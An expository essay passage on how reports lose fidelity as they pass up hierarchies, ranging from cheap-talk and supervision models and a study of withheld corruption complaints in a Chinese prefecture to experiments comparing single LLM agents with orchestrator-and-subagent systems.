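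If the director believed every figure, the supervisor would add 50,000 to each. Knowing this, she would subtract 50,000, and he would then add 100,000, so no exact figure would be credible. A rough report can still be credible, because a supervisor who may only choose between "small" and "large" might find that "large" brings him far more than he wants.

On a scale from 0 to 1, let t be the true need, y the grant and b the supervisor's bias, here 1/20. The director's loss is (y − t)² and the supervisor's is (y − t − b)². Crawford and Sobel proved that the supervisor will in effect report only which of several intervals t lies in. The director then grants the midpoint of that interval. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) use the same case, with t uniformly distributed, to compare ways of resolving disputes.

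The boundaries follow from one condition. A supervisor whose true need lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between reporting the lower one and the upper one, so the grant he wants, t + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Working this out gives

width of an interval = width of the one below it + 4b.

With b = 1/20, each interval is 0.2 wider than the one below. If there are three, their widths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4 must add up to 1, so w is 0.133. Four intervals would need 4w + 1.2 = 1, which would make w negative, so three is the maximum.

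| True need | Width on the scale from 0 to 1 | Grant |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0 to 133,000 | 0.133 | 67,000 |
| 133,000 to 467,000 | 0.333 | 300,000 |
| 467,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.533 | 733,000 |

To check the first boundary, take a true need of 133,000. The supervisor wants 183,000, which is about 117,000 from both 67,000 and 300,000.

The report is most precise when the need is small. A supervisor who wants more money is believable when he says he needs very little, but a request for a lot could mean he needs almost any amount from half a million upwards.

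More generally, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With a bias of 1/100 there can be seven intervals, and with a bias of 1/4 or more there can be only one, so the director learns nothing from the report. In each case, a longer explanation from the supervisor would not give the director any more information.

An honest, unbiased supervisor with a very small vocabulary would do about as badly. The next table compares them by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the grant and the true need.

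| Sender | Intervals | Mean squared error |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Honest, allowed two words | 2 equal | 0.0208 |
| Bias of 1/20, allowed any number of words | 3 unequal | 0.0159 |
| Honest, allowed three words | 3 equal | 0.0093 |

So a director who gets a vague report can't tell from its vagueness whether the sender had too few words or was biased. The widths of the categories offer a hint, since an honest sender in this example would divide the range equally. But he would also use unequal categories if, say, errors mattered less for large projects. Giving the sender more words is a better test. With ten words, the honest supervisor's error falls to 0.0008, while the biased one's stays at 0.0159.

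In this model, the director knows the supervisor's bias and corrects for it, so her grants are right on average. She loses precision but doesn't get the rosy picture that Downs described. She would get that picture only if she were unaware of the bias or didn't fully correct for it. Real superiors probably do some of each, and the theory doesn't predict the proportions.

The supervisor also loses, by 0.0184 on average, which is the director's error plus b². If he could bind himself to report the exact figure every time, he would always get 50,000 less than he wanted, and his loss would be only 0.0025. Both would be better off, but a promise isn't enough, because once he knows the true need he would rather exaggerate.

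### When another biased tier helps

In a hierarchy, the supervisor's report usually passes through someone else, who has interests of their own. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies chains in which everyone wants to influence the final decision. As long as each person responds to a given message in one fixed way, intermediaries can't improve what reaches the top. A more biased intermediary can only make things worse, and the order of the intermediaries doesn't matter. According to the paper's supplementary appendix, any outcome possible with a strongly biased intermediary is also possible with one less biased in the same direction.

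The result changes if someone in the chain acts at random. A supervisor with a bias of 1/4 always wants 250,000 more than the project needs, and as shown above, his reports are worthless when he sends them directly to the director. If the director believed him when he said "small" or "large", "small" would bring so little money that he would often say "large" about a small need. The director would then take "small" to mean an even smaller need and grant still less for it, until the supervisor never said it at all.

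Suppose a clerk between them files one in ten of the "large" notes as "small", at random. The director knows that a third of the "small" notes she reads are now misfiled large ones, so she grants 250,000 for a "small" note and 583,000 for a "large" one. Given these amounts, the supervisor prefers to say "small" when the need is below 167,000 and "large" otherwise. The misfiling loses some information, but without it the supervisor's notes would carry no usable information at all, so the mean squared error falls by a quarter, from 0.083 to 0.0625.

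This clerk has no interests and follows a fixed rule. But Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, showed that for any bias on the sender's part, there is some self-interested mediator who serves the director as well as the best neutral one could. It helps if the mediator's bias is opposite to the sender's, as with a budget officer who wants to spend less than the director does.

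But the gain depends on how bad direct communication was. In the uniform case, no go-between can bring the mean squared error below b(1 − b)/3. With a bias of 1/20, that is 0.0158, against 0.0159 without a go-between, so the extra tier would hardly be worth paying for. The gain also requires a go-between with suitable interests, and a middle manager who rose through the same district as the supervisor is more likely to share his bias.

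People may also write a report to persuade an intermediary rather than its final reader. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* models a sender who must convince each superior in turn before a proposal reaches the top. Two natural strategies in this model are to target the immediate superior or whoever in the hierarchy is hardest to persuade.

All these models assume that people calculate well, know each other's interests, and can read any amount. They show that interests alone can make reports vague or incomplete. We would need evidence from real offices to determine how much of the loss there comes from interests.

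### Bad news in experiments and companies

People are reluctant to deliver bad news even when it has nothing to do with them. In a 1970 experiment, described in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found that participants were more willing to pass on a message meant for someone else when the news was good. Lack of room can't explain the difference, since "bad news" is no longer than "good news". The participants also had no career at stake, so they may only have wanted to avoid an unpleasant moment. That motive is much weaker than the ones Downs had in mind, and probably more common.

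William Read's 1962 study, *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies*, found that managers who were keener on promotion told their superiors less accurately about the problems in their work, particularly if they didn't trust those superiors. The link with ambition alone could have another explanation, because ambitious managers may take on more work and have less time to explain it. The role of trust is harder to explain by a lack of time or of space on a form, because distrust causes neither. Charles O'Reilly also found in 1978, in both a laboratory and a field study, that people withheld more from a receiver they distrusted, especially information that made them look bad.

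Kung and Chen found in 2011 that during China's Great Leap Famine, provincial leaders with more to gain from promotion were more likely to falsify grain procurement figures, and that the falsification led to higher death rates. There is no obvious reason why clerks' mistakes in harvest figures would be more common where the governor hopes for a higher post.

### Complaints that stopped at the prefecture

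Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, could compare what officials knew with what they passed on because somebody leaked the emails of the propaganda department of a prefecture in south central China. A prefecture is the level of government between a province and a county. One of the department's jobs was to collect citizens' complaints from the internet and report on them to the province.

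The department summarized the complaints in daily, weekly and twice-monthly reports. It sent some of these reports to provincial officials and kept others inside the prefecture. Pan and Chen extracted 1,412 complaints, excluding exact duplicates, from the reports of January to November 2014. The province received 590 of them, or 42%.

| Complaints about | Total | Sent to the province | Share |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
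| Wrongdoing by the prefecture itself | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing by counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing by other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

About 43% of the complaints that didn't accuse the prefecture reached the province, roughly twice the share of complaints that accused it. A county counted as having ties if at least two members of the prefecture's leading party committee had been born or had worked there. The province heard, for example, that a police chief in one county had used torture to extract confessions, but not that city management police in another county had beaten citizens outside an officials' conference on social stability.

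The propaganda officials had a clear motive to leave things out. The prefecture's leaders, whom they monitored, controlled their promotion, and the province controlled the leaders' own promotion. Omission was also safer than falsification. A department that regularly reported genuine complaints appeared to be doing its job, and an investigator would have had trouble proving that it had left something out. In this respect the department resembled Tirole's supervisor, who can hide evidence but can't invent it.

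Limited attention doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Provincial officials can't read everything, so someone has to choose, but an honest official would presumably pass on the serious complaints, and the monitoring existed largely to identify officials who performed badly. Pan and Chen checked several signs of importance. Complaints that affected more than one household were 46 percentage points less likely to go up than individual ones, though the group of individual complaints was small, since 95% of the complaints affected several households. Complaints in milder language were more likely to go up than angry ones.

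The complaints were also already condensed, typically to a sentence or two each in a finished report, so including one more would have taken the department almost no effort.

Pan and Chen also controlled for whether the complaint came from personal experience, whether the province might hear of it through other channels, and whether the matter was the province's responsibility. The gap for complaints against the prefecture hardly changed. The evidence that the prefecture protected favoured counties is weaker. With all these factors included, chance alone would produce a difference that large just under 10% of the time.

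Even the stronger result is less certain than it appears, because the analysis treats each complaint as a separate decision, while the department sent or withheld whole reports with all the complaints in them. The emails also come from one prefecture and leave out telephone calls and meetings. However, the leaders there had ordinary career prospects, and Pan and Chen found the same arrangement of party positions in 45 of 54 randomly sampled prefectures.

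Most of the withheld complaints were still on public websites, where provincial officials could have read them, though searching for them would have been laborious. Pan and Chen cite other researchers' estimate that finding three years of strikes in the related posts on a single Chinese social network would take 2,080 hours of work. But they judge that the province had the resources to monitor more closely. They suggest its motive was too weak, because its leaders already held party posts that were senior for their level, while the prefecture's leaders still hoped to rise. Like other governments below the national level, the province relied mainly on reports from the level beneath it to learn of corruption there.

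## The view that a well-designed hierarchy can grow without losing fidelity

People who hold the third view blame most distortion on arrangements that could be changed. They accept that attention is limited and that officials have their own interests, but they deny that each added tier must make distortion worse. Provincial officials, for example, could have opened a few of those websites at random each week. They would have found some of the withheld complaints without reading everything, and the prefecture would have risked being caught with every omission because it would not have known where they would look.

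### Repeating what works for one tier

Williamson assumed that part of the head's intentions is lost at each tier. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, instead modeled employees who choose how much of the week to work. They showed that if employees can't tell when they are being watched, the number of tiers does not limit the firm's size.

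In Mookherjee's version, a supervisor divides his time equally among his subordinates. The more time he has for each one, the more likely he is to find out how much that person worked. If he finds that someone worked 80% of the week, that person gets 80% of the full wage. Anyone he doesn't check gets the full wage. An owner who does all the supervising herself can't keep hiring, because each new worker leaves her less time for the others, and eventually checks become so unlikely that hardly anyone works.

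Suppose that, working alone, she does best by watching ten workers. A full week's work brings in 1,000, but each worker works 80% of the week and so brings in 800. Wages average 600 per person. Her profit is 2,000, more than the 1,000 she could earn by doing production work herself.

She now promotes the ten to supervisors but checks them as often and pays them the same as before, so they still work 80% of the week. Since each supervisor works only 0.8 of a week, she gives him eight workers instead of ten. Each worker then gets a tenth of a week of supervision, as the first ten did from the owner, and so also works 80% of the week. She can then promote the eighty workers and repeat the arrangement below them.

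| Tiers of supervisors below the owner | Workers | Revenue | Wages of all employees | Profit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 10 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 80 | 64,000 | 54,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 640 | 512,000 | 438,000 | 74,000 |
| 3 | 5,120 | 4,096,000 | 3,510,000 | 586,000 |

In general, let n be the number of workers the owner can best watch alone, π her profit from doing so, and P the revenue from one person's full week. A new bottom tier of M workers then adds

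(M/n)·(π − P)

to her profit. If π is greater than P, every new tier pays, and each pays more than the last.

In this model, the supervisors' idleness doesn't compound from tier to tier. Workers waste a fifth of their week whether they have three tiers above them or none. Because supervisors also waste a fifth of their time, the firm needs one for every eight people instead of every ten, which it can afford however many tiers it has.

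The limit on the firm's size returns if workers know when the supervisor is coming, because they then work only while he is in the room. Keeping one worker busy for 80% of the week therefore takes 80% of a supervisor's week, and 80 workers need 64 weeks of supervision every week. The supervisors also work only while watched, so somebody has to spend 64 weeks watching them, and the same is true of each tier up to the owner. She has only one week, so adding tiers doesn't help her. If she can send supervisors round at random, one supervisor can again keep several people at work, and the firm can grow.

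Later researchers made the model more realistic, and the result mostly held. As Mookherjee recounts, Datta (1996) had the owner judge supervisors by their workers' output, and Tsumagari (1999) gave supervisors overlapping areas so that the owner could compare their reports. Neither change limited the firm's size under reasonable conditions, but bribery can. In an example of Datta's, the owner detects bribery from inconsistencies between audits at successive tiers, and these become rarer as the firm grows, which limits its size. In Tsumagari's model, the firm grows sideways instead of upward, and bribery sets no limit.

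The argument is a good answer to the claim that shirking must accumulate with height, but it has much less bearing on fidelity. The supervisors in the basic model report honestly, and they report only how many hours someone worked. Random checks also work by making people afraid of being caught. The district supervisor dropped the advice to retest number 11 because his form had one line per street, not because he was shirking, and the prospect of an inspection wouldn't have given him more room. Nor would it help a subagent fit more into a word limit.

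### Shortfalls that multiply

Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined this model with Williamson's. In Calvo and Wellisz's version, revenue depends on the number of workers M and on the workers' effort alone. Qian multiplied in the effort of everyone above them as well:

revenue = P·M·a₁·a₂·…·aₙ,

where a₁ is effort in the top tier and aₙ is effort at the bottom.

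In the example, each of the eighty workers under one tier of supervisors would now bring in 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 640. Total revenue would be 51,200 and wages would be 54,000, so the promotion that had raised the owner's profit by 8,000 would instead leave her with a loss of 2,800.

She could respond by asking for different amounts of effort at different tiers. Qian found that in the best hierarchy, effort and pay rise towards the top, where one person's shortfall reduces the output of everybody below. As the firm grows, effort and pay fall for its workers and rise for its top managers.

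Mookherjee objects that the limit on size comes entirely from control losses "which remain unexplained". If a supervisor's job is to make others work, his effort should matter only through theirs, which Qian's model already counts. Managers may do other things, but the model doesn't include them. Communication is an obvious candidate, since hard-working people given a careless brief may spend the week on the wrong wells. But the formula assumes answers to two questions of fact: how much damage a careless brief does, and whether that damage multiplies from tier to tier.

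Economists disagree about whether the model implies a limit to growth. Mookherjee reads it as implying one, but Goubko and Mishin read Qian as proving that profit keeps rising with size, though more slowly, so control loss can't stop growth.

*Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990) also derives a limit, but from conflicting interests. The owner knows less than her managers about what the firm can do, and the managers profit from that. She recovers part of their gain by paying them less than their work is worth at the margin. This makes the firm inefficient, and how inefficient depends on the length of the hierarchy. The paper explains more than Qian's formula does, but it gives no reason to expect a limit where subordinates have nothing to gain from what they know.

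### Compression as the purpose of a hierarchy

Other economists leave out shirking. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) surveys models in which everyone wants the same thing, but talking, reading and thinking take time. In these models, the purpose of a hierarchy is to let its head decide without reading everything, so reports are supposed to leave things out.

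Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modeled managers as processors of limited capacity. He judged a hierarchy by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn incoming information into a decision. The standard example is adding numbers. A clerk who adds one number a minute needs 1,000 minutes for 1,000 numbers. If ten clerks add 100 numbers each and an eleventh adds their subtotals, the work takes 110 minutes. With another tier, 100 clerks add ten numbers each, ten clerks add ten subtotals each, and one clerk adds the last ten, which takes 30 minutes.

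Addition is associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers doesn't affect the result, so adding up subtotals at each tier gives the same total however many tiers there are. The same is true of counts and of the largest value.

Combining averages from lower tiers can distort the result unless the reports have the right form. Suppose one district finds 10% of its 10 wells over the limit and another finds 30% of its 90. A division head who averages the two percentages gets 20%, but the true figure is 28%. If the districts report "1 of 10" and "27 of 90", the division head can add the counts and get the exact figure. This removes the distortion completely and requires one more number per report.

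This works only if somebody knows in advance which total the head will need and everyone adds correctly. Even then, she learns from the total only that twenty-eight wells are over the limit, not which ones they are or that it had rained for three days.

*Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* presents a later model in this tradition, in which a hierarchy still has a largest workable size because even exact totals can arrive too late. These delays add up from tier to tier until the top office's calculations are worth less than the office costs to run. In the model, the best hierarchy is smaller where conditions change quickly and larger where managers process information faster.

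In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, the hierarchy compresses information differently. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass up only those they can't solve, and specialists above them do the same. If each tier solves 90% of what it receives, 100 of every 1,000 problems reach the first specialists and 10 reach the next tier. The people at the top read about 1% of the firm's problems, but they read those in full. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical research has supported many of the theory's main implications.

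Garicano's workers need to know the limits of their own knowledge, whereas Radner's clerks need to know which question the head is asking. If workers wrongly think they have solved 2% of the 900 problems they keep, 18 mistakes stay at the bottom, more than the number of problems that reach the top. The supervisor who wrote that the owner of number 9 knew about the chromium thought he was passing on a solved problem. Even when a worker passes a problem up, a specialist who reads the worker's two-line description may solve a different problem from the one the worker had.

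The way an organisation divides its work determines how much information has to pass between its parts. Garicano and Prat describe a 1980 result by Jacques Crémer, who asked which units of a firm belong in the same division. Units in one division can adjust to each other once they know their costs, but transfers between divisions have to be fixed beforehand. The best grouping therefore makes those transfers as predictable as possible. For example, if sampling and retesting depend on the same weather, one person should decide both, so that nobody has to report the weather to someone else. Such grouping helps, but some tasks can't be divided so neatly.

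### Checking reports and what it costs

Many reports are neither sums nor unsolved problems, so a superior also needs ways to check them. Downs thought that second channels of information and ways to bypass the middle tiers look inefficient but aren't, because without them top officials can't find out how distorted the official channel is. *Inside Bureaucracy* also proposes correcting for a sender's known bias and using messages that nobody along the way can reword. All these remedies use some of the attention that the hierarchy was supposed to save.

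Suppose two people report on the same wells and each passes on a given fact 70% of the time. If they work independently, the director misses it 9% of the time instead of 30%. But she has twice as much to read, and when the reports disagree she has to find out who is right. If both reporters fill in a form with one line per street, both will leave out the rain, so their omissions aren't independent.

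Correcting for bias takes almost no extra reading. The director who received 73 favourable findings and 22 unfavourable ones through three officials could work out that there had been about 100 of each, if she knew what share of each kind they passed on. But she wouldn't know what the 78 missing unfavourable findings were about. She would also have to keep track of each sender's habits, and a sender who expects a correction can exaggerate more to make up for it.

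She can hear the inspector's own words by going around the tiers. But talking to all 625 workers for fifteen minutes each would take 156 hours, or about four working weeks. She can talk to only a few, ideally chosen at random for the same reason that Calvo and Wellisz's supervisors arrive unannounced.

A supervisor can avoid rewording a laboratory's results by forwarding the original sheet, but someone then has to read it. A form with a box for "retest needed" is quicker to read, but it leaves out anything its designer didn't anticipate.

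Downs proposed as a law that attempts to control one complex organisation tend to create another. His examples were the Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office, which have tiers of their own and so need attention too. He also noted that bureaus are cheaper to run when their members share the same goals, so they recruit people who already do. This removes a motive for distortion but doesn't give anyone more time to read.

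### Separate contexts for agents

Builders of agent systems defend compression with an argument much like the one in Radner's model. An orchestrator that receives only conclusions keeps room in its context for its plan and can compare findings that wouldn't fit side by side in full. Subagents can also search in parallel. Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research system describes an arrangement of this kind, which uses a lot of text. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures that a single agent uses roughly four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system fifteen times as many.

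Several agents may therefore do better than one simply because they use nearly four times as many tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine studies for this problem. A group of agents had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the model answered several times and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, combined its answers. In one study, single answers were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for groups of five debating agents and 74.7% for a plain vote among five answers.

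Many of these systems were debates among agents that had all read the same question, so their messages couldn't add new evidence. Delegation makes more sense when subagents search different files, because each has information the others lack. But the agents still have to share that information and use it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence among agents running an open-weight model, those agents did worse than agents that received messages with mismatched content, and worse than random guessing among the four options.

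### When an orchestrator pays

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and agent arrangement, giving each arrangement the same tools and the same total number of reasoning tokens. The nine models were of the 2025 generation and ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows average success rates for a single agent and for an orchestrator with subagents.

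| Task | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents | Relative change |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | −1% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50% |

Over all tasks and all four multi-agent arrangements, the average change was −0.3%, so the task mattered far more than whether there were several agents. In the financial tasks, one subagent could read company filings while another read the news and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined three largely independent findings. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed six blocks. In the multi-agent version, the orchestrator assigned one subagent to find the recipe, another to check an inventory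 that all the agents could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Crémer's point about where to draw the boundaries between divisions applies here to agents.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If so, stronger models have less to gain from delegating the same tasks. But the estimate draws on only six kinds of task, and the effect is no longer statistically clear when the analysis accounts for how similar results are within each task.

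Stronger models may also be better at delegating. Ali and colleagues tested six models from 2026 on 22 business tasks and found delegation to subagents reliable enough to use with only the two strongest. The researchers work for Writer, which sells the software they tested.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues only partly tests the builders' argument. Its budget averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, while a single subagent in Anthropic's description may use tens of thousands. The lone agent's context may never have become full enough for a separate context to help. Since the agents shared a fixed budget, every message they wrote also left fewer tokens for the work, so they could do badly even if each message was accurate.

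One of its measurements, how often agents failed to use something established earlier that they needed for the current step, is closer to fidelity. The rate was between 16% and 25% for single agents, 24% for groups whose answers a program merely joined together, and 8% with an orchestrator. This is the best evidence here for the third view, because the arrangement with an extra tier lost track of less information. However, it measures what agents used in their reasoning, and an orchestrator can make consistent use of incomplete reports.

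In the study, errors grew 17.2-fold in groups whose agents worked in isolation, 7.8-fold in groups whose agents debated with each other, and 4.4-fold in groups whose agents dealt only with an orchestrator. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. On average, a single agent failed 53% of the time, isolated agents 63%, debating agents 52%, and agents under an orchestrator 54%. Error growth did not predict success once the analysis controlled for the other features of each arrangement.

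An orchestrator can reduce errors only if it notices them. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), subagents make errors independently with probability p, the orchestrator catches a share d of them, and a single surviving error spoils the result. With n subagents, the chance of failure is then

1 − (1 − p·(1 − d))ⁿ.

If ten subagents each err 5% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one error gets past the orchestrator is about 40% if it catches none and 12% if it catches three quarters of them.

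The upper limit on d depends on what the orchestrator sees. If two reports give different chromium readings for the same well, the orchestrator can tell that one of them is wrong. But a report that leaves out the rain is consistent with all the others, so an orchestrator that reads only final reports has almost no chance of catching the omission by comparing them.

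## Whether a summary can carry what the next tier needs

An orchestrator can hardly notice such an omission, so it matters whether reports have to leave out anything it needs. The three views first disagree on this question. Williamson expected some loss even among people who want the same thing, while people who blame the senders' interests would expect an honest summary to be good enough. Radner's clerks lose nothing by passing on subtotals. Information theory, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, settles part of the disagreement.

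### A message tells no more than its source

Let Y be the right answer to some question, C the evidence, and M a message that someone writes from C without learning anything else about Y. According to a theorem called the *data processing inequality*, M tells a reader no more about Y than C does:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

*I* stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

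Anyone who has C can always do at least as well as someone who has only M, however clever or honest the writer of M is, because she could write M herself and then treat it exactly as its reader would.

Suppose a hundred wells like number 11 all have readings just under the chromium limit. Inspectors sampled fifty after heavy rain, and forty of those are really over the limit. They sampled the other fifty in dry weather, and only five of those are over. A reader who sees only the readings does best to call every well safe, and is wrong about 45 of them. A reader who also knows the weather calls the wells sampled after rain unsafe and the rest safe, and is wrong about 15. The weather supplies 0.40 bits of information per well about whether it is over the limit, and a report that omits the weather loses that information however well it is written.

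The theorem rules out a gain from summarizing, but the two sides of the inequality can be equal, so a summary need not lose anything the receiver needs. This happens when the receiver wants only a total and the summary gives it. A summary is *sufficient* if the receiver can decide as well from it as from the full evidence.

### One agent against several

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the inequality to argue for single agents. In their version, C is everything in a single agent's context, and M is the messages that agents in a group pass to each other. Since M is derived from C, the lowest error rate possible with C can't be higher than the lowest possible with M. The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context.

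One agent and five kinds of group had the same limits on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers, so that the groups could not win just by reasoning more. The questions required combining several facts. In the sequential group, which most resembles delegation, a planner divides the question into steps, agents work through the steps in turn and pass messages forward, and a final agent assembles the answer. In the debate group, two agents answer separately and then criticize each other. The table gives average accuracy for four models of the 2025 generation on two sets of questions.

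| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential group | Debate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, no arrangement could reason usefully. From 1,000 tokens up, the single agent stayed a modest three to four points ahead of the sequential group, while the debaters nearly caught up with it. Across 96 of the comparisons, including those at 100 tokens, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi finds that the groups trailed the single agent by an average of only 0.7 points and led in 32.

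Handoffs don't explain all of the shortfall either. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential group got wrong. In 23 of these, the right answer appeared in the group's reasoning but was later lost. But the single agent, which made no handoffs, lost right answers in the same way on 9 of the 72 questions that only the group got right.

The argument also applies less to an orchestrator that delegates a search. In these tests, the single agent had all the evidence from the start. When subagents search different files, no agent starts with the whole of C. The orchestrator could in principle read every file itself, and with perfect attention it would do at least as well. It could also read a few of them. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the same inequality to successive rounds of messages and shows that the limit no longer applies when a later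 step has fresh access to the evidence.

### Readers with limited attention

The weakest part of the argument, as Tran and Kiela recognize, is the assumption that a model makes full use of its context. If a model with a long context in effect works from a damaged copy of it, neither that copy nor a good summary can contain more information than the original, but the inequality doesn't determine which of the two contains more.

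To test this, they damaged the text. The single agent still did better when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced with random ones, but the sequential group did better at 70%. Deleting tokens produced no lasting reversal, and the single agent stayed ahead throughout when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic. The last condition is most like an ordinary cluttered context, so the results are thin evidence that clutter alone would make delegation worthwhile.

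The theoretical point is sound, though. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses the example of intercepted messages in code. An observer with unlimited computing power learns nothing new from the decoded text, but one with limited computing power learns a great deal. For her, processing creates usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds. A summary of forty files can likewise give a reader information she couldn't have extracted from the files herself.

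Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, put both costs into one model. A task has L steps, and each adds k tokens to a single agent's context. The alternative is a fresh agent for every step, which starts from a summary of s tokens. Let λ be the loss in reliability per token of context and h the loss at each handoff, both on a logarithmic scale so that losses add up from step to step. At step t, the single agent carries k(t − 1) − s more tokens than a fresh agent would, which costs it λ times that number. Adding this up from step 2 to step L and subtracting h for every handoff shows that delegation wins when

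L > 2(h + λs)/(λk).

In their example, an agent reconciles a ledger in which each transaction adds 400 tokens, and a summary takes 300 tokens. Each token of context carries a penalty, λ, of 0.000005, and each handoff carries a penalty of 0.02, or about a 2% chance of failure. The right-hand side is 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions by itself. If λ is zero, the agent reads a long context as accurately as a short one and delegation never helps, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion.

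Anchan and Sen then measured both costs for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, with a fresh agent taking over after every five transactions. They calculated that delegation should outperform a single agent from a depth of 10 transactions. It did at 20, 50 and 100, but they tested nothing below 20, so they have not confirmed that a single agent does better on short ledgers.

Limited attention can also affect instruction-following more than accuracy. With up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before an arithmetic problem, the same model gave a wrong number 6.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% without the prose. But it left out the answer line its instructions called for 25.5% of the time, compared with never when the prose was absent.

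A longer summary loses less information but takes up more of the reader's attention. In the model, the best length is the one at which the benefit of another token equals the burden of reading it. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *TeamGym* with GPT-5.5 on legal tasks. Raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, and raising it to 256 brought no further gain.

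Reports from people with nothing relevant to say can make the final decision much less accurate. In one experiment on tax cases, some participants had only source material that contained none of the key facts. The final decision was right 21.2% of the time when everyone's messages were included. When the researchers removed those participants' messages and changed nothing else, it was right 68.9% of the time. They can't tell whether the length or the content of the extra messages caused the harm.

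### Two honest reports that tell nothing

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) separate three requirements for a useful message. *Sufficiency* means the form of the message can carry what the decision needs. *Selection* means the sender picks out the relevant evidence, and *utilization* means the receiver uses it correctly.

In their example of insufficiency, a customer has ordered one of two types of connector. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely, and neither agent knows what the other knows. The receiver asks each agent how likely it is that the delivery matches the order, and both honestly and correctly answer 50%. The receiver learns nothing from this, because each agent would have given the same answer whichever type it had seen. If each agent instead named the type it had seen, the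 receiver would know for certain whether the delivery matched the order.

Unlike in March and Simon's uncertainty absorption, the doubts arrive intact here, and only the evidence is missing.

Chu and Shen measure this loss. They score predictions by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what turned out to be true. Let U be all the agents' private evidence, S what everyone knows, and P* the list of exact probabilities the agents would report. R* is the lowest average loss anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. The reporting loss is then

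Δ_P = R*(P*) − R*(U) = I(Y; U | S, P*),

which is the information about the answer that remains in the evidence after everyone has honestly reported a probability. For the connectors, R*(P*) is log 2 and R*(U) is zero. The reporting loss is therefore log 2, or one bit, which is all there was to know.

Sometimes a summary loses nothing the next tier needs. Suppose three agents know that an inspection that is right 75% of the time has found a machine faulty. Each also reads a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three sensors indicate a fault. The inspection alone makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1. Adding a sensor reading raises each agent's odds to 7 to 1, so each reports 87.5%. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343 to 1, which is too high because it counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice corrects this and gives 38 to 1, or 97.4%, the same answer someone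 with all the readings would reach. This works because each sensor errs independently of the others. In the case of the connectors, no rule for combining the two probabilities can succeed, because the connectors matter only in combination.

A fuller version of the connector task adds a capacity and a temperature rating. Chu and Shen tested three models on 60 combinations of order and product. With each model, combining the agents' probabilities by the corrected rule gave 44 right answers, while using a fixed rule to forward the specifications themselves gave 60. The two Qwen models had reported exact probabilities, so their entire shortfall came from reporting probabilities instead of specifications.

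Even 44 overstates how much the probabilities help. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, so a receiver who always answered "incompatible" without reading the reports would be right 72% of the time, compared with 73% with the reports.

### Choosing what to send without knowing the question

In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent has an error code, and a second has a manual that gives a yes or no for each of 16 or 64 codes. If the second agent has to write first, it must do so without the code. Within a limit of 64 tokens, a message written by a fixed rule could hold seven entries, which included the right one in only 29 of 100 cases. The reader guessed in the other cases and got 74 right in all. When the first agent sent its code before the second replied, the two Qwen models got 100 out of 100. They also got 100 when every agent had the code from the start, so the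 lower score was due to the sender not having the code.

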